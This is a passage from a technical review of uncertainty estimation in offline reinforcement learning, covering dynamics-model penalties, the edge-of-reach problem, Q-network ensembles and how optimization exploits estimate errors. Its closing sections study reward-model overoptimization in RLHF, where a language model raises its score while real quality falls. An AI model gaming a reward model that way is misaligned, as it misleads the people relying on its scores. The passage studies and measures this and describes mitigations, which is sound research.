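The first four penalties do track the model's errors, and MOPO's aleatoric formula is only slightly worse than the others. But on HalfCheetah, all four did much worse on the policies that exploited the model, which are the ones a penalty has to catch. With a correlation of 0.61, a penalty can still be low where the error is large. If penalties and errors followed bell curves with this rank correlation, about 9% of the steps in the top tenth for error would receive a penalty below the median.

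Lu and colleagues also found that errors in a single rollout tend to come in spikes. The model predicts well for a while, makes a large mistake, and then often predicts well again. So they tested how well each penalty picked out the spikes. When they compared a step from the worst tenth of errors with one from the rest, the ensemble standard deviation was higher on the worse step about 90% of the time. It was less precise when they counted only the worst 1% of errors as spikes. Its average precision was then about 0.25, meaning that roughly three in four flagged steps were false alarms, averaged over possible thresholds.

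The same penalty tracked a step's distance from the recorded data less well, at 79% instead of 90%. In one Hopper rollout, the model made a large error close to the data and accurate predictions far from it. Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may succeed partly because of unfamiliar but accurate steps, which a penalty on unfamiliarity alone would discourage.

### How much the choice of penalty changes the return

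Better correlation only matters if it leads to better policies. Lu and colleagues replaced MOPO's penalty with the ensemble standard deviation, lengthened the rollouts to 20 steps, and adjusted λ automatically so that the average penalty on the data stayed near 1. Using these settings on every dataset raised the average D4RL score from 34.2 to 49.0. Tuning the penalty, λ, rollout length and number of networks separately for each dataset raised it further, to 65.2, with statistically significant gains on 9 of the 12 datasets.

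The search chose the ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine datasets and MOPO's own penalty on three, including the Hopper dataset on which MOPO had done badly. The score there rose from 24.9 to 105.8 using the same formula for u, but with λ at 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. Yu and colleagues had tried only the values 1 and 5 for each. So a poor result with a penalty doesn't necessarily mean that the uncertainty estimate is poor.

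The size of the penalty can also depend on the number of networks. The penalties of MOPO and MOReL are maximums, so they tend to increase as networks are added, and a λ chosen for seven networks may be too large for twelve. The ensemble standard deviation changed much less as networks were added. Lu and colleagues found no number of networks that was best across robots, datasets and penalties.

Comparisons between whole methods are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues report that the code released for MOReL has no absorbing HALT state, although MOReL's theorem depends on one, and that the reward function appears to be hand-coded rather than learned. They consider it unclear whether MOReL beat MOPO because of its form of pessimism or because of other design differences.

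### How small errors carry a rollout away from the data

The model makes each prediction from its previous predicted state. Suppose it adds an error of 0.01 at every step, and the robot's dynamics enlarge any deviation by 10% per step. The imagined state is then off by 0.06 after 5 steps, 0.57 after 20 and 11.6 after 50. By that point the rollout may be far from any recorded state, and both the prediction and its estimated uncertainty are extrapolations.

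Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, prove a bound that shows how quickly this can undermine an estimated return. If the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states is at most ε at every step of a rollout, the model overestimates the return by at most

2 · r_max · ε · Σ γᵗ (t + 1),

where r_max is the largest reward and the sum runs over the steps, starting from t = 0. The factor t + 1 appears because a step suffers from its own error and from all earlier ones. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the possible overestimate is 1.2 for a rollout of 11 steps, which could earn at most 10.5. For 101 steps it is 54 out of a possible 64.

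A penalty doesn't necessarily grow as errors accumulate, because it rates each prediction separately, from whatever state the rollout has reached. Suppose a walking robot is about to fall, but all the networks confidently predict that it stays upright. The rollout then continues through familiar upright states. Every later prediction may be accurate, and its small penalty appropriate, even though the real robot would never have reached those states. In the theorem behind MOPO, the penalty at the single mistaken step has to be large enough to offset all the reward that the robot would lose by falling. The recoveries that Lu and colleagues observed after spikes are therefore only partly reassuring.

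### A perfect model and a failed policy

Short rollouts limit accumulated error, but Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a serious side effect in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the learned model in the standard procedure with the true simulator and left everything else unchanged. The policies should have improved if model error were the main problem, but they did not.

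The table compares RAVL, the paper's own remedy, with MOBILE, a dynamics-penalty method that had some of the best D4RL scores. It averages the paper's results over three datasets for each robot.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
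| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With perfect dynamics, MOBILE's policies for Walker2d were barely better than random. Sims and colleagues describe the results with perfect dynamics as complete failure, which is fair for Walker2d and for two of the three Hopper datasets. On HalfCheetah, scores fell only a little, and on one dataset the score rose slightly.

The result applies beyond MOBILE because a perfect model removes the penalty. If every network in the ensemble matched the true dynamics, they would all make the same prediction and none would predict any noise, so u would be zero everywhere. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE would then be identical, and raising λ would not help. For MOPO, this holds only because the robots are deterministic. In a noisy environment, a perfect model would still predict the noise, and MOPO would still penalize it. Sims and colleagues also blended the learned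 model with the true one in steps and tried five values of λ up to 200, and MOPO still failed as the model approached perfection.

To see why learning fails, suppose that rollouts last two steps, that one of them goes from state A to B to C, and that no policy can reach C from a recorded state in fewer than two steps. The program stores the steps from A to B and from B to C. It updates A's value using B's, and B's value using C's. But no stored step starts at C, so the program never corrects C's value, even though the values of A and B depend on it. Sims and colleagues call C an edge-of-reach state, meaning that some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but none can reach it earlier.

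This is the same extrapolation error that occurs in ordinary offline Q-learning, but here it arises at C. The agent can try any action elsewhere in the model, but it never acts from C because the rollout always ends there. The policy then steers toward whichever edge-of-reach states have inflated values. Because one network computes all the values, raising B's value can also raise C's. If C's value were always 5% above B's, each update would multiply B's value by about 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.04, and it would grow without limit.

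On Walker2d, the Q-values passed 10¹⁰ without a penalty. Model error could explain values that large only if the imagined rewards were around 10⁸ per step, but they averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards. On the other two datasets that Sims and colleagues checked, the imagined rewards were slightly lower than the true ones.

They confirmed the explanation in a simple world where the agent moves around a plane and the model is exact. Full episodes lasted 30 steps, but rollouts stopped after 10. The policy improved at first, then began to aim for states it had never acted from, and finally ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary state at the edge. When the researchers corrected the values of only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states that came up in training, the agent learned the task.

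Dynamics penalties had apparently been suppressing the problem by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the dynamics networks disagree more, so the penalty discourages the policy from going there. But MOPO's penalty correlated only moderately (0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets) with disagreement among Q-networks, which is high at edge-of-reach states.

RAVL drops the dynamics penalty and trains several Q-networks, usually ten, toward the target

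r + γ · (lowest estimate of the next state's value among the Q-networks).

RAVL also uses An and colleagues' technique for keeping Q-networks diverse. In ordinary offline learning, taking the lowest estimate across the networks penalizes any action that differs from the logged behavior. RAVL trains its Q-networks on rollouts of the current policy, which cover that policy's actions almost everywhere except at the edge of the rollouts' reach, so the penalty falls mainly there. With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 on 12 D4RL datasets, against 80.0 for MOBILE, and usually needed about a third as many rounds of training. It also kept working when the learned model was replaced with the true dynamics.

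Sims and colleagues point out that models for the main D4RL tasks are already very accurate over short rollouts, but they don't claim that model error is harmless. In harder tasks, where the agent sees only camera images, they got better results by keeping a dynamics penalty alongside the Q-networks. But their experiment shows that a good D4RL score doesn't establish that an uncertainty estimate is accurate, because a penalty can raise the score by keeping the policy away from edge-of-reach states even if it measures the model's errors badly. This may also partly explain why Lu and colleagues' longer rollouts helped.

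### Letting uncertainty set the length of a rollout

A learned model's accuracy varies across states, so a fixed rollout length is too long in some and too short in others. MBPO lengthens its rollouts on a schedule as training proceeds, but uses the same length for every state. MACURA, a method by Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, instead compares the predicted distributions of every pair of networks and ends each rollout when the average difference exceeds a threshold. The researchers report that on simulated robots it learns better policies from less data than earlier methods of this type.

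The paper's bound requires both the imagined rollout and its real counterpart to stay where the model is accurate, but the program can't observe the real one and monitors only the imagined one. It also treats agreement among the networks as a sign of accuracy, assuming each network is flexible enough to represent the true dynamics. That flexibility isn't sufficient, because in the drug example every network could have represented the true effect exactly, yet all of them agreed on the same wrong one.

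Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) found in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the usual way of generating rollouts adds to the errors. The program picks a network at random for each step, so when the networks disagree, the simulated state jumps among their predictions. Uncertainty about the dynamics then looks like randomness in the environment, and the extra spread carries into every later step.

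The Infoprop method averages the networks to estimate the environment's own noise and treats the variance of their means as model error. It then generates states whose spread matches the estimated noise alone. It also tracks how much uncertainty about the real system's state remains after each step. A rollout ends if a single step is more uncertain than 99% of predictions on the recorded data, or if the running total gets too high. The second limit addresses the weakness of step-by-step penalties by ending rollouts in which many small uncertainties add up.

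On Hopper, Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the real distribution of states, while MBPO's 11-step rollouts were already widely spread. Infoprop's policies matched or outperformed MACURA's on several robots. But on a simulated humanoid, learning was unstable despite the excellent imagined data. The researchers attribute this instability mainly to overfitting in the Q-networks.

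Infoprop assumes that the networks' average prediction is essentially unbiased wherever the rollout continues. If all the networks share an error, as in the drug example, averaging doesn't remove it, and a limit on disagreement would probably not stop the rollout. MACURA and Infoprop were also built for agents that keep collecting data and can often use it to correct a confident mistake, but an offline agent can't do this.

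### Averaging over models instead of penalizing

Neubay, which scales up Ni and colleagues' penalty-free slot-machine agent, treats each network in the ensemble as one possible version of the world. It draws one network at the start of each rollout and keeps it throughout. The policy uses the history of the rollout, so it can learn to identify which version it is in, which would be impossible if the network changed at every step.

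Without a penalty, overestimated Q-values become the main danger, and long rollouts reduce it. A rollout of H steps gives the target

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ · Q(last state),

so the weight on the Q-value at the end is γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.006 for 512. Neubay's rollouts typically last between 64 and 512 steps, and most of the target comes from rewards that the model predicts. Ni and colleagues extend the analysis by Sims and colleagues to show why this helps. Edge-of-reach states may still exist, but an inflated value at the end of a long rollout hardly affects the states at the start.

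The model has to stay reasonably accurate for hundreds of steps, so Neubay cuts off a rollout when the disagreement between its networks exceeds a high percentile of the values on the recorded data. A strict limit protects against model error, but it shortens the rollouts and puts more weight on Q-values where the networks have begun to disagree. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, versions with short rollouts failed because of severe overestimation. The method did best on low-quality datasets and on medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, where staying close to the logged behavior helps less.

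Averaging still protects the agent only if enough networks in the ensemble predict the bad outcome. In the example of the two doses, suppose a fraction p of the networks predict that dose B is worth −100 and the rest predict 12. The average is 12 − 112p, which falls below dose A's value of 5 once p exceeds one in sixteen. With ten networks, an agent choosing for a single patient would therefore reject dose B if just one network predicted −100. If none did, the average would be 12, and the agent would choose the fatal dose.

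## How ensembles of value estimates behave

An agent can measure how much its Q-networks disagree about an action's total future reward, instead of how much dynamics models disagree about the next state. RAVL, the method of Sims and colleagues, does this. But a Q-network learns partly from its own estimates or those of other networks, and which estimates each network learns from affects both the ensemble's values and how much its networks disagree.

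### How uncertainty travels back from later steps

Suppose a hospital's records contain many referrals to a clinic, and the policy being trained would give dose B once the patient gets there. The referral is familiar, and a dynamics model predicts its immediate outcome well. The referral's Q-value is still uncertain because it includes the uncertain value of dose B. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) call uncertainty about the immediate outcome "myopic". They contrast it with value uncertainty, which depends on everything the policy does later.

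In the earlier example, five networks valued dose B at 0, 8, 12, 16 and 24, with a standard deviation of 8. If the referral earns no reward itself and γ = 0.99, each network trains its value for the referral toward 0.99 times its own value for B. The five referral values then have a standard deviation of 7.92. Fifty familiar steps before dose B, the standard deviation would still be about 4.8.

When many steps are uncertain, the total uncertainty depends on whether their errors are related. If each step adds an error with a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of about 7 when the errors are unrelated, because they partly cancel, and 100 when the same error recurs at every step.

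Variances can travel backward through time much as Q-values do. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) used this to derive an upper limit on the variance of a Q-value, and *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) gives an exact equation:

U(s, a) = γ² · [u(s, a) + average of U(s′, a′)]

Here U is the variance of the Q-value, u is the part that comes from uncertain dynamics at the current step, and the average is over the possible next states and the policy's actions there. The equation requires a full set of Bayesian beliefs about the dynamics. Zanger and colleagues note that such results apply when the agent never revisits a state.

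Ensembles of Q-networks have no comparable guarantee. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) argues that earlier Bayesian methods wrongly treat each training target as a sample of the true value. A target is a recorded reward plus a current estimate of future reward, so even a very large number of targets can share the same error.

### Taking the lowest of N estimates

An and colleagues built SAC-N on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside two Q-networks. SAC-N trains N networks toward the same target, which, as in RAVL, uses the lowest estimate of the next action's value. The policy also chooses its actions by the lowest estimate. On 18 D4RL datasets for simulated robots, SAC-N averaged 84.5, compared with 16.2 for ordinary SAC with two networks. CQL, a leading method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions without estimating uncertainty, averaged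 73.7.

Some tasks needed very large ensembles. Ten networks were enough for HalfCheetah, but An and colleagues used 200 to 500 for Hopper. On one Hopper dataset, the score was 0.8 with 2 networks, 7.3 with 50 and 100.3 with 500.

This is partly because the minimum falls slowly as networks are added. For independent estimates that follow a bell curve, taking the minimum has the same effect, on average, as subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. That multiple is only 1.54 for ten networks, 2.25 for fifty and 3.04 for 500. The lowest of N estimates tends to fall near the value that each estimate has a 1 in N chance of falling below, and the tail of a bell curve thins so quickly that this value moves slowly as N grows. Going from ten networks to 500 therefore only about doubles the penalty, and reaching six standard deviations would take roughly 600 million networks.

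Based on those figures, using 500 networks to set the penalty weight probably takes more computation than necessary. Subtracting 3.04 standard deviations from the mean of fifty networks should give about the same penalty, provided the spread is the same.

Neither approach can fix a spread that is a hundred times too small. In the earlier drug example, the ensemble's disagreement was 0.3 and its error was 30. Using the lowest of ten estimates would subtract about 0.46, and using the lowest of 500 would subtract about 0.91.

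The penalty can also build up because the minimum enters every target. Suppose the networks still differ by a standard deviation of 1 at every step after training toward the same targets. With γ = 0.99, the penalties can add up to 154 for ten networks and 304 for 500. This makes SAC-N more cautious than a single minimum would, but small disagreements about familiar actions build up in the same way.

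### Making the networks disagree near the data

An and colleagues traced the need for so many networks to the gradients of the Q-functions. A network's gradient near a recorded action points in the direction in which changing the action raises the estimated value fastest. Policies performed worse when the networks' gradients pointed in similar directions.

Suppose an action consists of two numbers, and two networks have gradients of length 1 that point 10 degrees to either side of the same line. If the policy moves the action one unit along that line, both networks predict a gain of 0.98. If it moves the action one unit sideways, one network predicts a gain of 0.17 and the other a loss of 0.17. The disagreement is smallest in the direction with the largest predicted gain, which is where training will push the policy.

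EDAC, the second method in the paper, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes similarity between the networks' gradients at recorded actions. When the gradients point in many directions, any move away from a recorded action lowers at least some networks' estimates, so the lowest estimate falls. EDAC averaged 85.2 on the same 18 datasets, using at most 50 networks on each.

The weight on this term, η, can matter a great deal. These are scores on four Hopper datasets, always with fifty networks:

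| Data | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |

Simply forcing the networks to differ doesn't work. On expert data for Walker2d, An and colleagues tried a term that rewards a larger spread of Q-values at recorded actions. At its highest setting, the standard deviation was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, and the policy's return was 368. EDAC's standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5, and its policy's return was 5,236. EDAC did better because its Q-values varied much more for unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones.

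The disagreement among EDAC's networks comes partly from a rule the designer imposes, much like the random prior functions of Osband and colleagues. The rule makes disagreement grow with distance from the recorded actions, whether or not the networks' shared extrapolation would have been correct. This can be sensible for a robot, but a larger disagreement produced this way is not evidence of a larger error.

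### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N and EDAC train every network toward one shared target. For the referral, that target is 0.99 times the lowest value for dose B, which is 0, so all five networks learn that the referral is worth 0. The uncertainty about dose B therefore lowers the referral's estimated value but no longer appears as disagreement among the networks.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that this can go badly wrong. They compare it with independent targets, where each network learns only from its own estimates and the method subtracts the ensemble's standard deviation at the end. They analyze networks so wide that training follows a known formula. The two penalties are then

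- independent targets: √(average of (S · D)²)
- shared targets: S · √(average of D²)

D is the disagreement that random starting weights cause among the networks after one round of training. S describes how changes to the targets spread to other estimates over many rounds.

The shared penalty can be negative because S may contain negative numbers, whereas the independent penalty is a square root and can't be. Suppose a Q-function includes a term w · x, and pessimism lowers the shared target by 5 for a record at x = 1 because the networks disagree about what comes next. Fitting that target lowers w by 5, which raises the prediction at x = −0.9 by 4.5. If the networks' standard deviation there is 1, subtracting it still leaves the estimate 3.5 higher than it would be without pessimism.

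With independent targets, the same disagreement gives w a standard deviation of 5, which contributes a standard deviation of 4.5 at x = −0.9. Combining this with an unrelated spread of 1 gives a total of about 4.6. Subtracting that total lowers the estimate, as intended.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether such cases are easy to find by generating 1,000 small random datasets, fitting linear models and discarding any simulations where training could diverge. In 221 of the simulations, the supposed penalty was a bonus for at least one state–action pair.

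The opposite problem can occur when S contains only positive numbers. Shared targets are then at least as pessimistic as independent ones, and often far more so. With a new disagreement of 1 at every step, shared targets subtract up to 100 in total, whereas independent targets subtract about 7 if the disagreements are unrelated.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested ensembles in a simple simulation. They placed an agent on a line from −1 to 1, removed all data between −0.33 and 0.33, and evaluated a policy that always moves right. Value estimates to the left of the gap should be very uncertain, even though the data cover those states, because the policy must cross the gap from there. Estimates to the right should have little uncertainty. The ensemble with independent targets reproduced this pattern. Shared targets also gave reasonable lower limits here, so their flaw doesn't appear in every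 case.

The researchers then built MSG, which trains independent networks and has the policy maximize their mean minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. By the formula for minimums, taking the minimum instead would require roughly 19,000 networks to match a multiplier of 4 at a single step. They tested MSG on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must learn to cross a maze from recordings of wandering runs and gets a reward only near the goal. Each maze has two datasets. The table includes IQL, a method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions.

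| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

When Ghasemipour and colleagues switched to shared targets, a change of two lines of code, the agent failed on these mazes whether it used 4 or 64 networks. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise reports scores of 0 for SAC-N and EDAC on the medium and large mazes.

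On the easier robot tasks, the results are less clear. With four networks, sharing the lowest estimate worked as well as MSG, but with 64 it got significantly worse on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues, using a different implementation, had found that adding networks helped. Later work has used both designs. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses independent targets, while *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from SAC-N and notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble to perform stably.

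Independent targets don't guarantee diversity either. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an ensemble whose networks were trained independently on separate parts of the data but still differed very little and underestimated the uncertainty.

### Cheaper substitutes

With 64 separate networks, MSG trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single-network version. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three less compute-intensive designs from ordinary prediction, in which the members share most of their weights. The fastest, which separates the members only at the last layer, ran at 88% of single-network speed. All three did reasonably well on the easier robot tasks but failed on AntMaze in most settings. More recently, the rank-one ensemble of Nguyen and colleagues also tries to reduce the computation needed.

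Zanger and colleagues replace the ensemble with a single learner. Their method, UVU, starts with a network g whose random weights never change. It invents a reward for each recorded step,

g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the evaluated policy would take next. With these rewards, g is exactly the policy's Q-function. A second network, u, then tries to learn g from the invented rewards alone. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u can recover g. Otherwise an error remains, and its square serves as the uncertainty.

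For the referral, suppose g assigns 4 to dose B at the clinic. No record contains that dose, so training never corrects u's starting value of 1, and the error is −3. Training computes u's value for the referral from u's wrong value for B, so the referral's error is 0.99 × (−3) = −2.97. A familiar action that leads to an unfamiliar one therefore correctly gets a high uncertainty.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half of UVU's expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained Q-networks. They also tested UVU with ordinary networks in a grid world with four colored doors. The data came from a policy that was expert at most tasks but systematically failed at some, such as opening doors on the north wall. Before each attempt, the agent could reject a fixed number of tasks, and it was then scored on one of the rest.

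On the largest grids, rejecting tasks at random gave an average return of 3.39. Ensembles of 3, 15 and 35 networks reached 4.64, 6.09 and 6.53, and UVU reached 6.72. Random network distillation, a novelty score based only on the current step, reached 2.25. Most of the tasks appear in the data, so novelty at the first step doesn't indicate which ones the agent will fail.

This is good evidence that value uncertainty can rank tasks by risk, but the agent didn't need to know how large its errors were. The proof shows why estimating their size would be harder. UVU never uses the real rewards, so if its error matches an ensemble's variance, that variance can't depend on them either. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the value errors ten times larger but leave the ensemble's disagreement unchanged. The same is true of Young's linear ensembles. *UNIQ* (2026) also notes that the scale of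 ensemble disagreement depends on the task, and corrects for this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set thresholds.

A method that matches an ensemble is also only as useful as the ensemble. Ghasemipour and colleagues widened their networks on the line with the gap, using the same mathematical setup as the UVU proof. The disagreement became very small and lost the desired pattern. The pattern remained under a different setup, which lets very wide networks keep learning features from the data.

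### High scores and accurate uncertainty

As with dynamics models, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that the uncertainty estimate is reliable. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that ReBRAC, which has no ensemble, is competitive with SAC-N and EDAC on the standard robot tasks. On some datasets, MSG also needed a second term that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this term necessary when the data were narrow, such as recordings of experts only, even though an uncertainty penalty is supposed to catch policies that depart from such data. The term was needed because an ensemble trained without examples of bad actions can't predict their values well.

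Scores can also change when someone else runs the method. An and colleagues reran UWAC, the dropout method of Wu and colleagues, on corrected versions of the datasets. UWAC averaged 50.8, lower than the 52.4 averaged by BEAR, the method it was meant to improve. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers commonly tune offline methods with unreported trials in the real environment, which isn't an option for an agent that can't safely experiment.

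*RE-SAC* (2026) compared value estimates with the returns that a policy actually earned on four simulated robot tasks. A version with shared minimum targets had the lowest error on three of them, while a version with more independent targets was more diverse but somewhat less accurate. This is evidence against treating independence as better in every respect. But the comparison used only one training run per method and scored each ensemble by its most accurate network, which an agent could not identify in advance.

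Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, examined the uncertainty estimates directly. They froze a partly trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart, trained Q-functions with random prior functions on its experience, and measured the true values by running the policy from chosen states. Ordinary training gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere, whether the policy visited a state often or hardly ever.

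They trace the problem to the prior functions. When a Q-network contains a fixed random function, the trainable part has to fit the real reward plus the change in that function from one step to the next. This change acts as noise in the reward, and repeated updates spread it through the values. Their remedy uses separate networks to learn the reward, cancel the random function on the data, and carry what remains back through time. With this remedy, uncertainty on the cart task fell in familiar states, stayed high in unfamiliar ones, and tracked the actual errors better. On a simulated cheetah, the gain appeared only when the random functions were smooth enough. Even with the remedy, some predictions in rarely visited regions of the cart task were badly wrong.

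An ensemble can become better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs while its uncertainty becomes a worse predictor of error. On eight ordinary prediction datasets, Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared a bootstrapped ensemble with one that uses their own type of random prior function. They measured how often a badly predicted unfamiliar input received a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. The new prior raised this from 73% to 84%, but the average correlation between uncertainty and error fell from 0.30 to 0.18. On a dataset about power plants, the new ensemble gave the badly predicted unfamiliar input the higher uncertainty 91% of the time, but the correlation between its uncertainty and the size of the error was only 0.015. A penalty based on that estimate would discourage unfamiliar actions in general but barely distinguish harmless ones from dangerous ones.

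## What happens when a policy is optimized against the estimate

An uncertainty estimate can be right about almost every action and still fail as a penalty, because training searches for the action with the highest penalized score rather than sampling actions at random. A bad action can earn that score if the agent overestimates its value and underestimates its uncertainty. A wider search is more likely to find such an action.

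### How search finds the gaps

Suppose an agent considers 500 dangerous actions, each of which looks good enough to win if the penalty misses it. If each has an independent 1% chance of escaping the penalty, the probability that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A test on randomly chosen dangerous actions would correctly measure the penalty as 99% reliable, but the agent would almost certainly choose a dangerous action.

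A narrower search lowers the risk. With 10 dangerous actions, the risk is 9.6%, and with 69 it is about 50%. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, the agent must consider about 50,000 actions to find 500 dangerous ones.

Similar actions also tend to share errors. If the 500 actions form 50 groups of ten, and each group escapes or fails to escape as a whole, the probability that at least one action escapes falls to 39%. If all 500 escape or fail to escape together, it is 1%. The expected number of escapes is five in every case, so correlation makes failures rarer but larger. Correlation can also help a policy that learns by small adjustments find dangerous actions. Once one escapes, its neighbors probably do too, and training can follow the rising score toward the worst of them.

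Search also favors actions whose estimates are wrong by chance. Suppose 500 actions are equally good and should have the same penalty. The errors in their estimated values and penalties are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 3 for the values and 1 for the penalties. On average, the action with the best penalized score is overvalued by about 8.6, and its penalty is about 1 too low.

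Small ensembles produce this kind of noise by themselves. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. If the members' predictions are independent draws from a bell curve, the standard deviation measured from five members is less than a third of the true one for about 2.1% of actions. With ten members, that share drops to 0.06%, and the chance of finding at least one such underestimate in a search over 500 actions falls from near certainty to about 25%. Adding members therefore reduces underestimates that arise by chance, but not those that arise because all the members have learned the same mistake.

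Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a limit on how much search can gain from errors. Suppose an agent picks the best of K candidates by the ensemble's average score. If large errors in that average are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation s, the chosen candidate is overrated on average by at most

s · √(2 ln K),

plus any error that is the same for every candidate. This is 2.1s for 10 candidates, 3.5s for 500 and 5.3s for a million, so the possible overestimate grows slowly.

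The condition on large errors is strong. In the drug example, the error keeps growing with the dose, and a search can keep raising the dose. The bound extends to a search that learns from earlier scores only if the errors stay as well behaved given everything the search has already seen. Afrin and Shihab warn that this second condition can fail when a policy trains against the scores.

### Reward models as a measured case

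Researchers have measured these effects most thoroughly in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and a language model then trains to produce responses that score highly. The reward model learns from a fixed dataset, much like a Q-network in offline reinforcement learning. Overoptimization, a form of reward hacking, occurs when the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls.

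Even before any optimization, disagreement can be a weak guide to error. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model to judge summaries. Each copy started with a new random final layer and was trained on its own sample of comparisons between summaries. They generated the labels with another trained reward model so that they would know the correct probabilities exactly.

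The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving calculated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Yet the ensemble's overall predictions were well calibrated in tests against human labels. Gleave and Irving suspect the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

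Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had much more success. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label the training data and judge the final responses. They trained five smaller reward models on its labels. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

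The first test used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the program returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score eventually led to overoptimization, but using its lowest score or adding a variance penalty did not.

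Overoptimization was harder to prevent when training the language model itself. The two pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until the researchers also penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point. A weight of 0.01 on this penalty was enough and reduced performance only slightly. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, and performance fell noticeably.

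The disagreement measurements suggest why the variance penalty worked. With noisy labels, disagreement rose to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy maximized only the mean, but by only about 20% when the objective also included the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy exploited responses that some members overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this. Because the gold model both labels the data and evaluates the outcome, the experiment can't detect errors in the gold model's scores.

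### One formula for the pessimistic rules

Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are limits or approximations of a single formula,

−β · ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each member's score and a smaller β means more pessimism. In the example where five networks value dose B at 0, 8, 12, 16 and 24, a very large β gives the mean, 12. A β of 8 gives 8.3, and as β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score, 0.

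Subtracting the variance divided by 2β is a good approximation when β is large. At β = 8, the approximation gives 8.0. At β = 1, it gives −20, but the exact formula gives 1.6 and no network predicts less than 0.

The exact result is never below the lowest score from any of the networks, so if they value B at between 10.5 and 13.5, no choice of β brings it below dose A's value of 5. A large enough variance penalty can, but it would also reject many harmless actions on which the networks disagree just as little.

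### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles on human-annotated data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each model five times per task. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

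The reward models agreed much less about which responses were best. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. The models also disagreed more as a policy was trained against one of them, especially when their pretraining differed.

Ensembles were more useful when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n sampling on a summarization task, summaries selected by the largest single reward models beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles of five models with the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and ensembles with separate pretraining reached 90%. When the policy itself was trained, overoptimization was also rarest with separately pretrained ensembles.

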